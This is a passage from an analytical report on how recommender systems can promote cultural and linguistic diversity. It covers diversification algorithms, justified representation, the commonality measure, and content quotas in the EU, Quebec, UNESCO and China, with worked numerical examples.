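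A few users changing their feeds can still make a difference to creators. Suppose a platform's default feed gives a small language 1% of attention, and one user in twenty switches to a feed that gives it 20%. If everyone reads the same amount, the language's share almost doubles, to 1.95%, which could be enough to keep some of its creators publishing. The option to switch wouldn't help the Kyrgyz-speaking children whose YouTube homepages mix Kyrgyz with Russian, unless someone changed the feed for them. The default is likely to affect most people's cultural exposure much more than the controls do.

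### Values missing from the list

People can only choose values that the designers have included. In the Alexandria experiment, 84 people given a single framework named a value they found missing. Two researchers judged that the full library covered 55 of these requests, though they agreed with each other only moderately. Even its 78 options left out some values, including "queerness", "great wealth accumulation" and "cultural values".

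There is better reason to think the Schwartz list is complete, because psychologists designed it to cover the main human motives and have tested it in many countries. But its categories can be too broad to pick out a value specific to one culture. A Māori user might want more posts that express *whanaungatanga*, a sense of kinship built through shared experience. Giving more weight to caring and tradition would bring up some of these posts, but also many about other families and customs. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their list may miss culture-specific values, and suggest adding ones that communities identify themselves.

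Some people with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while some of those limited to five found it hard to leave values out. Sliders also can't express conditions, such as wanting caring and public safety to count only in political posts. This is one reason the researchers are interested in letting people describe their wishes in ordinary language, as *Bonsai* does.

Kolluri and colleagues propose a "marketplace of values" in which communities write their own definitions and anyone can subscribe to them. This would let a culture describe what it values in its own terms, but someone would still have to decide which submissions to accept and when to merge two that overlap. The researchers leave open whether a steering committee should do this or whether anything that breaks no rules should be accepted. If moderators merged values by how often they appear together on X, as the researchers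 did for the original library, a small community's value could be absorbed into a more common one that came earlier in the list.

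## Choosing a varied set instead of the highest-scoring items

Even when people choose their own values with sliders, the feed still scores each post separately. Someone who turns up the tradition slider may get twenty posts about the same festival. A platform can prevent this by judging the list as a whole. It usually does this when re-ranking, so it can choose only from items that passed earlier stages and filters.

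### Penalising near-copies

Maximal marginal relevance builds a list one item at a time and marks down items that resemble those already on it. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization* (1998), give the example of a reporter researching airline disasters. The search returns more than thirty articles in a row about the same crash, and the reporter may give up before reaching a different one. With their method, the system instead picks, at each step, the remaining item with the highest

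λ × value − (1 − λ) × similarity

where similarity is the item's likeness to the most similar item already on the list, and λ is the weight on value. (Goldstein and Carbonell used relevance to a search query in place of a value score.)

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the list already has one song. A near-copy of that song has a value of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9, so it scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.346. A different song, with a value of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.1, scores 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53 and is added next. The near-copy would be added first only if λ were above about 0.91.

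The penalty reduces repetition but does little to help works that the value model scores low. A Welsh song with a value of 0.30 and no similarity to the first song scores 0.21, which is still lower than the near-copy's score.

Goldstein and Carbonell wanted users to set λ themselves, starting at about 0.3 to survey a subject and moving to about 0.7 to go deeper. In a pilot with five undergraduates, four chose the varied ranking for their final search. One student planned to use the varied ranking to find a topic and then switch to the ordinary ranking for closely related articles.

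Instagram applies a similar penalty to notifications. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes multiplying each notification's relevance by a factor between 0 and 1 that is lower for notifications that resemble recent ones. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying this cut the number of notifications and raised the click rate. Sending fewer weak notifications could raise the click rate even if people clicked less in total.

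A determinantal point process compares whole sets instead of adding items one by one. It treats each item as an arrow, with its content as the direction and its quality as the length, and favours sets whose arrows span a large volume. For two items with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the chance of selection is proportional to

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

If value is used as the measure of quality in the example above, the system is about 4.3 times as likely to pair the first song with the different one as with its near-copy. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in pass Culture, an app through which the French government gives young people credit to spend on culture. This version draws the set at random, so a user who refreshes the page gets a new selection.

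### Matching a person's several interests

Calibration gives each of a person's interests about the same share of the list as it has of their past choices. In an example by the Netflix researcher Harald Steck, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get recommendations that are about 70% romance and 30% action. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, review 53 papers on the idea. Most of the methods look for the list with the highest

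(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × mismatch

where λ is now the weight on calibration. The usual measure of mismatch is

sum of p × log(p / q) over all genres

where p is a genre's share of the person's history and q is its share of the list. Designers commonly mix 1% of p into q, because a missing genre would otherwise make the mismatch infinite.

For Steck's viewer, the mismatch is 1.13 for a list of ten romances, 0.15 for nine romances and one action film, and 0 for seven romances and three action films. The first action film removes most of the mismatch, so a system with a small λ may include only one. The list can also leave out very small interests entirely. Including one Welsh song in a list of ten lowers the mismatch if Welsh songs make up 3% of a person's listening, but raises it if they make up 1%.

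Calibration helps preserve variety between people because each list reflects its owner's tastes. How it affects the variety each person sees depends on that person's history, and Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note in their review that it can reduce variety for someone with a single interest. It can't introduce a culture the person has never encountered. If earlier rankings narrowed someone's listening, calibration will keep it narrow. One method in the review therefore combines each person's history with target shares that experts set for the whole system.

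### Minimum shares and reserved exploration

A minimum share reserves part of the list for a group or category, whatever the user has chosen before. The minimum has to apply near the top of the list. If a platform reserves 20% of a 50-post feed for a group but puts all ten posts at the end, someone who reads only the first fifteen posts sees none of them.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a rule that avoids this. A group that makes up a fraction ℓ of participants should get as close as possible to ℓ × k of the top k places, for every k, provided its members agree on that many items. A group with a fifth of the participants would get about one of the first five places and two of the first ten. A group with 2% would not earn a full place until the fiftieth. In shorter lists, a platform could give such small groups a place on some days and not others.

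A platform can also set aside room for items outside a user's known interests, to find out whether the user likes them. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a test of this on 10% of users of Dewu, a Chinese shopping app. A separate channel suggested up to 16 new interests per user and fetched 40 items for each. About 26.5% of the channel's items were novel to the user, compared with 16.2% from other channels, and the share of novel items among those shown to users rose by 4.62%. Several measures of engagement also rose, by 0.07–0.3%. However, the channel only supplied candidates, which later stages could still rank low. Reserving places in the final list would more reliably ensure that users see such items.

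### Justified representation

Minimum shares usually require someone to name the groups in advance. Under justified representation, a rule from research on electing committees, groups are identified from people's votes. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to choosing which comments to highlight. Suppose n users vote and the platform will show k items. The rule requires that in every group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same item, at least one member approves of at least one of the items shown.

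Suppose ten readers vote on which items fill a platform's five slots. Six readers approve of items 1 to 5, two approve only of item 6, and two approve only of item 7. Choosing the items with the most approvals selects items 1 to 5, with six approvals each, and leaves four readers with nothing they approve of. With ten readers and five slots, justified representation requires that if two readers approve of the same item, at least one of them gets an item they approve of, so items 6 and 7 must be included. If three of items 1 to 5 fill the remaining slots, total approvals fall from 30 to 22, but every reader gets something they approve of.

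The guarantee is fairly weak. Items 1, 6 and 7 are enough to satisfy it here, so the other two slots could go to items nobody likes. It also doesn't entitle a group to its favourite. In the earlier example of bridging between two large groups and a small one, 90% of the small group approved of item B. Once B is on the list, the members who don't approve of it are too few to have a claim of their own, so the guarantee doesn't require including C, the item the small group likes most.

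Revel and colleagues, who all worked at Meta, define the price of the rule as the highest possible total score without it divided by the highest possible with it. For the ten readers, this is 30/22, or 1.36. The price has no upper limit when the score comes from a classifier that ignores people's votes, and with bridging scores it can be as high as k. But if users fall into γ groups, each with an item that all its members approve of, and γ is less than k, the price is at most

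k/(k − γ)

With three groups, the limit is 1.6 for eight slots and 1.06 for fifty. With seven groups and eight slots, it is 8. Representing a few large groups therefore requires little sacrifice in score, but representing many small cultures in a short list may require a large one.

The researchers tested the rule on ten questions about campus protests, choosing eight comments for each. The data came from two sessions of about 300 people each on Remesh, an online discussion platform.

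| Score used to choose comments | Users with nothing they approve of, without the rule | With the rule | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Classifiers for qualities such as curiosity and respect | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The classifiers' choices already satisfied the rule on all ten questions, so their true price was 1. The figure of 1.18 comes from the researchers' quick method, which first picks widely approved comments until the rule holds and only then chooses by score. The other prices were low partly because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy the rule, leaving at least six of the eight slots free.

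### Comparing the rules on the same votes

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared proportional rules with bridging and several other methods. It also used Remesh data on protests, from six questions with 105 to 307 American participants each. People answered in their own words and voted on a few of one another's answers. Remesh's software estimated the missing votes, and the researchers counted a probability of agreement above 50% as approval. They called two questions controversial because, when five answers were chosen at random, more than 20% of participants approved of none of them. For the other four questions, the figure was under 5%.

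They compared seven methods:

- Random selection, repeated 100 times.
- Engagement, which picks the opinions with the most approvals.
- Bridging, which picks the opinions with the highest minimum approval rate across political groups.
- Diversity, which tries to leave no opinion far from every chosen one.
- Justified representation, with any spare slots filled at random.
- Balanced justified representation, which also assigns participants to the chosen opinions in nearly equal numbers. It would give the six like-minded readers in the earlier example three items between them.
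- Their own rule, DiverseBJR, which adds a preference for opinions that differ from those already chosen.

They tried ChatGPT as well, but left it out of the main results because it sometimes returned too few opinions.

Two of their five measures concern representation. One is the percentage of participants who approve of none of the chosen opinions, and the other is the median of that percentage across political groups. The third measure, consensus, takes each chosen opinion's lowest approval rate in any political group and reports the highest of these rates. The last two measures use the distance between opinions, which is the share of participants who voted differently on them. The coverage gap is the largest distance from any opinion to the nearest chosen one, and redundancy is the share of chosen opinions that nearly duplicate others.

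The table summarises the results for short lists on the controversial questions.

| Measure | Best method | Bridging | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation, overall and by political group | Usually DiverseBJR, with two or three opinions | Better than engagement, usually behind the proportional rules | Similar to random selection, or worse |
| Coverage gap | Usually diversity | Generally better than engagement | Usually worst |
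| Consensus | Bridging | Best | Similar to the proportional rules |
| Redundancy | Diversity | Usually worse than the proportional rules | Usually worse than the proportional rules |

Bridging and diversity came first on measures they were designed to optimise. Bridging left fewer people unrepresented than engagement did, but usually more than the proportional rules did. It also requires data on people's political leanings, while the proportional rules require only their votes.

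The proportional rules did not always perform best. In lists of moderate length, the diversity rule sometimes represented more people than justified representation or its balanced version. On the less controversial questions, both balanced rules generally covered the range of opinion worse than bridging in longer lists. The redundancy results probably deserve little weight, because Hafid and colleagues set the distance threshold for near-copies at 0.8, so two opinions could count as near-copies even if 80% of participants voted differently on them.

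The researchers repeated the analysis on data from a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people in the UK to check that the estimated votes had not produced the results. They used 174 groups of five people, each of whom had voted on the others' opinions. The proportional rules again did well, though engagement represented the most people when the task was to choose a single opinion. But choosing among five opinions is very easy, and the check could not include bridging because the data did not record political leanings. The finding that bridging trails the proportional rules therefore depends on the protest data alone.

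The researchers also based the comparison only on existing votes and showed nobody the resulting lists. It therefore can't show whether people would read the chosen opinions, feel represented by them, or write and vote differently once they knew the rule. It also covers only a single list shared by everyone, while most music and film recommendations are personalised.

### What variety costs users

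In theory, a list can be varied without being worse for users. Peng and colleagues model a person who will watch only one film. If the films' value follows an exponential distribution, Steck's 70/30 split is almost exactly the best long list for that person.

The best list can even contain more items from the less popular category. Suppose each romance has a 50% chance of satisfying someone who wants a romance, and each action film has a 10% chance of satisfying someone who wants action. Action films should then make up about 87% of a very long list, because a viewer who wants one needs many more attempts to find a good one. By the same reasoning, a platform that can't tell which Welsh songs a listener will like should offer more of them. This argument fails if people consume everything on the list, as with an automatic playlist, because under the model it is then better to fill the list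 with the most likely genre.

One large field test found a large drawback to choosing varied recommendations. For ten days, Ibrahim and colleagues gave each of about 400,700 pass Culture users one of three versions of their recommendations. One was the existing system, and the other two used a determinantal point process to choose 60 varied items from 1,000 candidates. Only one of these two considered the user's tastes when making that choice. The diversity score measures how new the recommendations were to the user and has a maximum of 6.5.

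| Version | Click rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.54% | 3.132 |
| Varied, with personal tastes | 0.34% | 3.512 |
| Varied, without personal tastes | 0.29% | 3.590 |

With personal tastes included, the diversity score rose by 12% and clicks fell by 37%. If the items people clicked were about as new to them as the rest, the total novelty of what they clicked fell by about 29%. Showing people more unfamiliar culture may have led them to explore less of it, though the researchers did not report how new the clicked items were or what people went on to book. In offline tests, predicted relevance had fallen by only 24%. Predicted relevance and clicks are different measures, but the gap is a reason for caution about offline results.

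Other tests found much smaller losses. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial in which users could switch between a standard and a more varied ranking. The click rate was 65.37% for the standard ranking and 62.07% for the varied one. The paper recommends making variety an option that users control. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a system designed to recover interests that ordinary training had neglected. In a test on 10% of traffic at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, users' interests broadened, the number of daily users rose by 0.069%, and short-term engagement did not fall.

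Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found only one field test of calibration. The test matched the popularity of recommended items to each user's past choices and promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate. They also review an online study by Alves and colleagues, in which well-tuned calibration led 500 people to choose lesser-known, lower-budget films without lowering their opinion of the recommendations. Participants noticed the list was fairer only when the system told them.

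The results probably differ partly because Kuaishou and the calibration test looked for variety within people's existing tastes, while pass Culture steered people towards things they had not tried. Companies may also be more willing to publish successes than failures. Clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction, especially over ten days, because a teenager who reluctantly tries the theatre once may be glad of it for years.

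Some studies define satisfaction in a way that makes more varied content lower it. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, simulate a recommender that takes account of people up to a chosen number of steps away in a user's social network. Including more distant people reduces the clustering of opinions but also lowers satisfaction. They define satisfaction as closeness between the content and the user's current opinion, so content that challenges the user always counts as less satisfying.

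### Deciding which differences count

All these methods depend on someone's decision about what makes two items, or two people, different. pass Culture's diversity score gives 2.5 points for a new category of activity, 2 for a new type of venue, 1 for a new subcategory and 0.5 each for a new venue and a new genre. A manga reader's first circus show therefore earns a lot of points, while a first book in Breton earns none for its language. Meta's *Instagram diversified notifications* (2020) recommends mixing photos with videos where possible, though a feed could mix both and still show only basketball, and it describes variety of subject as the hardest kind to maintain.

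Justified representation needs no labels for groups or genres, but somebody still has to decide whose votes count. Revel and colleagues ask whether to count the votes of all a platform's users or only those who saw the post. If the platform is choosing ten items, a group needs to make up at least 10% of the voters to have a claim to representation. Suppose Kyrgyz speakers are 40% of users in one town but 2% of users overall. They would have a claim if the platform counted only the town's votes, but not if it counted everyone's.

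The right amount of calibration also depends on the recommender's purpose. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) relates measures for news recommenders to different theories of democracy. A liberal theory assumes that readers know best, so recommendations should closely match their interests. A participatory theory puts more weight on matching the complexity of articles to each reader's needs.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes correcting for the fact that some political groups post more than others. A platform could make each person's feed representative of the population, or it could make only the combined content of all feeds representative, which would let individual feeds stay one-sided. Users could also set how far their feed moves towards a representative mix, on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform would still have to decide which groups the mix should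 represent. If it counted only political groups, a representative feed could contain nothing in a minority language.

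## Cultural goals set by public broadcasters and governments

Long before recommender systems existed, public broadcasters such as the BBC had a duty to serve the whole public when deciding what mix of culture to offer. Many governments also set quotas for domestic programmes on radio and television. Researchers and legislators are now applying both approaches to online recommendations. They may want everyone to encounter certain works, including people who would never have chosen them, whereas a personalised feed selects works to suit each user.

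### Why a population might need to share variety

*Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) introduced commonality, a measure of a population's joint exposure to chosen categories of culture. It grew out of a year of discussions between two computer scientists and two media scholars, who drew on the public service broadcasting principles of reaching everyone and offering a diverse range of culture.

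Ferraro and colleagues connect both principles to cultural citizenship, the idea that full membership of a society includes seeing one's own culture represented with dignity and being able to sustain it. Personalisation can give a minority plenty of its own culture while everyone else sees none of it. They cite the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who held that ethnic minorities' quality of life depends on the whole society knowing more about their experience. They also cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that citizens' compassion depends on access to varied works that engage their emotions.

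The weakest step in this argument is the claim that exposure leads to respect. People may scroll past an unfamiliar film, or watch it and dislike it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, inserting posts that contradicted party stereotypes worsened users' experience and had no significant effect on polarisation. A good film may have more effect than those political posts, but the commonality study didn't test whether exposure changes attitudes.

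### The formula

Editors first choose the categories, such as films by women or films from West Africa. The measure then estimates how familiar each user will become with each category. It assumes that people read a list from the top, and that after each item they continue with probability γ and otherwise stop. In a long list, a user therefore reaches position j with probability γ^(j − 1), and the familiarity of user u with category g is

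F(u, g) = (sum of γ^(j − 1) over the positions j that hold works from g) / (number of works in g)

If γ is 0.9 and the category contains ten works, a list with one of them in first place and another in eleventh gives a familiarity of (1 + 0.35)/10, or about 0.13. Commonality multiplies the familiarity of all m users:

C(g) = F(1, g) × F(2, g) × … × F(m, g)

Ferraro and colleagues interpret this as the probability that every user becomes familiar with the category.

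Most measures of diversity average across users, but commonality multiplies their familiarities with a category, which gives very different results. Suppose one recommender gives two users familiarities of 0.8 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.4 each. The first has the higher average (0.45 against 0.40), but the second has twice the commonality (0.16 against 0.08). A single user who sees nothing from the category brings commonality to zero, whereas in an average, another user's high familiarity can make up for it.

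This measure reflects the principle of reaching everyone, but it is very strict for a platform with millions of accounts, since one unusual account could cancel out the exposure of all the others. In the researchers' tests, the measure ranked recommenders fairly consistently even with only a sample of users.

Commonality does not require people to see the same works. In the earlier example, four people each see four items from a catalogue with four genres. If each person sees only their own favourite genre, commonality is zero for every genre. If all four see the same four items, one from each genre, each person sees a quarter of every genre. This is also true if each person sees one item from every genre but no two people share an item, so the last two arrangements get the same score (ignoring the order of the items). Yet people who have all watched the same Senegalese film have something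 to talk about, which may not be true if their viewing was split among ten Senegalese films. If the goal is shared conversation, broadcasters also need to measure how much the items users see overlap.

Familiarity also depends heavily on the size of the category. A person who sees five of ten Breton films has a familiarity of 0.5, while one who sees five of 5,000 films by women has a familiarity of 0.001, so the scores for two categories can't be compared directly. To combine them, Ferraro and colleagues rank the recommenders within each category and add up the ranks. Editors can also select a smaller set of works from a large category.

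Two further assumptions limit what a broadcaster can learn from the score. The first is that everyone starts with the same knowledge, so the score doesn't distinguish a Yoruba speaker from someone who has never heard Yoruba. The second is that familiarity depends only on what people probably see, whether or not they understand or enjoy it.

### Tests on films, music and books

Ferraro and colleagues compared commonality with existing measures on three public datasets: ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people, listening data from 18,711 Last.fm users, and ratings of 37,232 books by 7,279 readers. They chose categories of creators and works that recommenders tend to neglect, including women, independent producers and several non-Western regions. They used rank correlations to check whether commonality and each existing measure put a set of recommenders in the same order.

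| Measure compared with commonality | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (precision) | −0.12 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Fairness (divergence from equal exposure of categories) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Distance between the items in a list, by genre | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The researchers conclude that commonality captures something the other measures miss. It clearly differs from accuracy, but less clearly from distance within a list. Correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 mean that commonality and distance within a list put roughly nine in ten pairs of recommenders in the same order. A platform choosing among these recommenders could usually pick the one with more varied lists and get higher commonality too. But the two measures may agree this often because the recommenders were mostly built for personalisation. They could agree much less for a system designed to reach everyone.

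The researchers also changed the recommendations. For each place in a list, the system took the next item from the user's personalised ranking with probability p, and otherwise took one from the editors' categories, rotating through them. Within each category, the works the user was most likely to enjoy came first. With p at 0.8, about four items in a list of twenty would come from the editors' categories. As p fell, commonality rose and accuracy declined gradually.

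The researchers did not show these lists to a real audience. They judged accuracy from past ratings, which give little sign of how people would respond to unfamiliar works. They acknowledge that commonality can't be checked against a later outcome, as a click prediction can, so the case for it rests on the argument about citizenship. They also based the measure on broadcasters' principles but did not test it at a broadcaster. Editors at the Swedish public broadcaster already rate stories for public service value, but a score for each story doesn't show whether the whole audience encounters the range of stories.

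### Europe's share of the catalogue

Governments have mostly regulated what services offer, which is easier to count than what each user sees. UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026) found that 24% of the parties to its cultural diversity convention have domestic, regional or language quotas for subscription video services. The figure is 62% among developed countries and 5% among developing ones. Quotas for free-to-air television are about twice as common, at 47% overall. UNESCO attributes the gap in developing countries partly to their limited capacity to regulate global platforms based abroad.

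The best-known quota is in the European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as amended in 2018. Member states must ensure that on-demand video services fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and give those works prominence. The 30% is binding, although UNESCO describes it as recommended. Services with a small turnover or audience are exempt. The directive sets no percentage for prominence, which services can provide by giving European works a dedicated section, a search option or a place in advertising. The quota does not cover music services or videos that users upload to YouTube.

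Under the European Commission's guidelines, services count titles, with each season of a series as one title. Suppose a service has 6,000 titles, of which 1,200, or 20%, are European. It could reach 30% by adding about 860 European titles, perhaps cheap old ones. Deleting 2,000 titles from other continents would also bring the share to 30%, but would leave subscribers with less variety.

European works also include works from some countries outside the EU, among them the United Kingdom. In Grece and Tran's figures, European works made up 23% of television seasons in the catalogues, with 13 percentage points from EU countries and 10 from European countries outside the EU. A service could therefore meet much of the quota with British series in English, and the rest without any works in Latvian.

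### Quebec's Bill 109

Quebec has gone further with Bill 109, which gives its government power over recommendations as well as catalogues. The National Assembly adopted the bill unanimously in December 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). When culture minister Mathieu Lacombe introduced it, he said that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes."

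According to the law firm Fasken's summary, *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate Discoverability of French-Language Cultural Content* (2026), the Act applies to online video, music and audio services and to makers of smart televisions. The government can regulate what counts as original French-language content, how much of it a platform must offer, and how the platform recommends, promotes or displays it. A company that disobeys a ministerial order faces a fine of $30,000 to $300,000. A platform can agree on substitute measures with the minister if they achieve the Act's aims at least as well.

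The Act adds a right to discover and have access to original French-language cultural content to Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms. Blakes, another law firm, expects this to let residents seek legal remedies. It also notes that the government may set quotas both for works originally in French and for content "available in a French version". A dubbed American series would count towards the second kind of quota, which would help people who want to watch in French but do little for French-speaking writers and actors.

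The Act comes into force only after the government has made detailed regulations. The quota was still undecided in September 2026, according to *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes* (Plante, 2026). During the provincial election campaign, the Parti Québécois cited Europe's example and promised to aim for about 30% in negotiations with the platforms. Its leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, mentioned meetings and negotiations but not penalties.

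The regulations will need to specify whose recommendations count. If 30% of everything a platform recommends in Quebec had to be French-language works, the platform could comply by showing only those works to 30% of its users and none to the rest, or by making them 30% of what it shows every user. The total is the same, but commonality is zero in the first case and positive in the second. The first arrangement would serve French speakers well, while the second would better suit a government that wants the whole province to share the language.

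CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, objects that quotas don't suit services with very large or user-made catalogues. It notes that YouTube adds 720,000 hours of content a day. For 30% of that to be in French, people would have to upload 216,000 hours of French content every day, which YouTube cannot arrange. This is a strong objection to a catalogue quota for YouTube, but a weaker one to a rule about recommendations, which YouTube does choose.

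It is also unclear whether Quebec can enforce the Act. Blakes notes that courts have long treated broadcasting as a federal matter, and that the federal Broadcasting Act has explicitly covered streaming since 2023. The federal government, by contrast, has been moving to end Canadian content obligations for American streaming companies. In June, Macrae (2026) reported in *Creative industry slams government on move to dismantle CanCon obligations for streamers* that writers' and filmmakers' groups were criticising the move. In August, dozens of cultural organisations asked Prime Minister Mark Carney to keep the companies' financial contributions to Canadian content, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cultural sector urges Carney not to scrap streamers’ CanCon financial contributions* (2026).

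### A possible UNESCO protocol

An international agreement could strengthen the legal position of governments that want such rules. In June 2025, the parties to UNESCO's 2005 convention asked its secretariat to continue studying an additional protocol on the digital environment, along with other legal options. They also decided to update the convention's guidelines to cover generative AI, according to CDCE, a Canadian coalition of cultural organisations.

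The convention's committee discussed the study in Paris in February 2026, but accounts of the outcome differ. IFCCD, an international federation that campaigns for a protocol, reports that member states agreed to recommend that the Conference of Parties adopt one. ECCD's *New ambition for cultural diversity and AI at UNESCO* (2026) describes almost unanimous support for developing a protocol, which is a weaker commitment. SUFE's *Nineteenth session of the Intergovernmental Committee* (2026), a summary on a Chinese university's website, reports that the committee reviewed the study's results but mentions no recommendation. These accounts suggest that most governments want work on a protocol to continue, and that nobody has yet agreed on its contents.

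The committee also put off the revised guidelines, partly because of disagreement over AI. IFCCD had objected to language recognising a "right to use AI" as part of artistic freedom, and wanted stronger copyright protection. The next Conference of Parties is due in 2027. IFCCD notes that a protocol adopted there would still need further approval within the United Nations system. It would also bind only the countries that ratified it. The convention's members are 160 countries and the European Union, but not the United States, where most of the largest platforms are based.

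### Whether quotas change what people watch

According to UNESCO, availability is necessary but not sufficient for people to discover a work. Someone who looks at 40 titles on the home screen of a service with 6,000 sees less than 1% of the catalogue. A quota can change the rest of the catalogue without changing those 40 titles.

The European viewing figures don't show whether the 30% rule works. European television's share of viewing time was almost the same as its share of the catalogues. This could mean that quotas lead people to watch more European series, or equally that services buy the European series people already want. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to track viewing before and after a quota began and compare it with viewing in similar countries without one.

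There is better evidence that prominence affects what people watch. In the Netflix experiment described earlier, making some categories of title more prominent shifted viewing in ways the researchers' model could largely predict. A rule about recommendations should therefore affect viewing more directly than a rule about catalogues, but it will probably change viewing less than it changes recommendations. Suppose French-language works rise from 10% to 30% of recommendations, and people choose the added works half as often as the others. The French share of viewing from recommendations would rise from 10% to about 22%, and total viewing from recommendations would fall by 10%.

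Critics can reasonably object that people subscribe to a service to watch what they like. In the pass Culture trial, pushing users towards unfamiliar culture cut clicks by more than a third. One reply is that the trial lasted ten days, which is too short to judge by. Another is that producers who can count on an audience have a reason to make the next series, and viewers who don't watch the first may enjoy the second. The same reasoning supports requiring streaming companies to help pay for local works, which can increase production without changing anyone's recommendations.

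Colombia attracted Netflix and Amazon productions with a 40% cash rebate and a tax credit, which brought in more than US$499 million of investment. UNESCO warns that relying on global platforms in this way can push independent producers aside and make content more similar.

### Who defines the protected culture

A public goal replaces the platform's judgment of value with somebody else's. Ferraro and colleagues want editors to choose the categories by drawing on "value communities", groups of people who know and care about a kind of culture and argue about it among themselves. The editors would revise their choices as those communities changed and as new commonality scores came in, which would keep the system from being a fixed value model. The proposal leaves open who appoints the editors and which community they should believe when two disagree.

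The categories in the researchers' own tests show how much power editors would have. The researchers divided Africa into five regions for music but treated it as a single category for books, so a book recommender could improve its score with Nigerian novels alone. No one intended to exclude Malagasy writers or musicians, but recommending them would improve the score much more under the finer division.

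Quebec's government will face a similar choice when it defines original French-language content. St-Pierre Plamondon said he wanted Québécois cultural content to regain its place on every platform, but the 30% he proposed was for French-language content. That category includes French-language films made in Paris and excludes English-language albums by Montreal bands. Unless the regulations distinguish Québécois content from other French-language content, films from France could fill much of a quota that voters expected to help Quebec's film-makers.

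Supporters of public goals can reply that platforms already make these decisions. Their rankings also favour some cultures, and outsiders can rarely see how. Quebec's regulations will be public, and people can challenge them in court or vote for a party that promises to change them. This is a good argument for making the decisions in public, though a government may still prefer culture that flatters it. Public broadcasters usually try to reduce that danger by keeping editors independent of ministers, but Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that such independence can be fragile.

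### Smaller cultures inside the protected one

Protecting one culture can also push out smaller ones that share its territory. For example, a home screen in Quebec might show twenty songs, with seventeen in English, two in French and one in Innu, an Indigenous language spoken in the province. A 30% quota for French would require four more French songs, which would replace four of the others. If the service drops the songs it expects people to click least, the Innu song will probably be among them, leaving only French and English on the screen.

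Governments can also reserve space for smaller cultures. UNESCO reports that South Africa allocates half of an annual broadcasting budget to independent productions in African languages that earlier policy had marginalised, and to those from regions outside the largest cities. Ethiopia's public broadcaster has programmes in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. A rule for streaming services could count Innu songs towards the same 30%, or require that the extra French songs replace only English ones.

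Such protections must share a limited number of places. If editors choose ten categories and a list of twenty items has four promoted places, at least six categories get no promoted place. Rotating the categories gives each one a turn over several days, which works better for a music service people open daily than for one they rarely use. A very small language may benefit more from a separate channel or a subsidy than from an occasional place in everybody's recommendations.

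### Mainstream values and varied feeds in China

China requires platforms to promote approved values and also discourages repetitive recommendations. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to uphold "mainstream values" and to feature content that fits them prominently, such as on home screens and lists of trending topics. They also encourage services to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items. In a campaign that began in November 2024, regulators told platforms to vary their recommendations and stop pushing near-identical content to keep users hooked. Repetition remains a public concern. *用好算法，留存更丰富的文化记忆*, a September 2026 article in the state newspaper Guangming Daily, describes the common experience of watching a few videos of one type and then being shown many more.

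A platform can meet demands for both variety and approved values if variety means variety of subject. A feed of Sichuan cooking, Peking opera, astronomy and basketball covers varied subjects, and every item can express approved values. This could be an improvement for someone who used to get fifty dance videos in a row. Within-person variety of subject would rise, but the range of values would stay narrow or shrink. Featuring the same approved items on everyone's home screen would also tend to reduce between-person variety.

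The demands conflict when variety includes disagreement about values, which is the kind of variety that guards against mistaken values. A novel that questions official history might be what a reader's feed lacks, but a service that must promote mainstream values has a reason to rank it low. If a filter has already removed the novel, no rule for mixing subjects can bring it back.

China's approach also poses a problem for commonality as a measure. If officials chose patriotic films as a category and every user saw many of them, the score would be very high. The formula gives the same result whether independent editors or a ministry chose the category. Ferraro and colleagues can answer that they assume a democratic media environment and several categories that broaden people's experience. But then the safeguard comes from institutions rather than the formula, so a high score means little unless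 one knows who picked the categories and what the filters removed.

European and Canadian governments also promote culture they value, but their approach differs from China's in more than degree. A 30% quota for European works sets a minimum for one kind of work and does not restrict the values expressed in the rest, whereas China's duty to uphold mainstream values applies to the whole service. Films outside the European quota can still compete for up to 70% of the catalogue, but no share is open to films that conflict with China's approved values.
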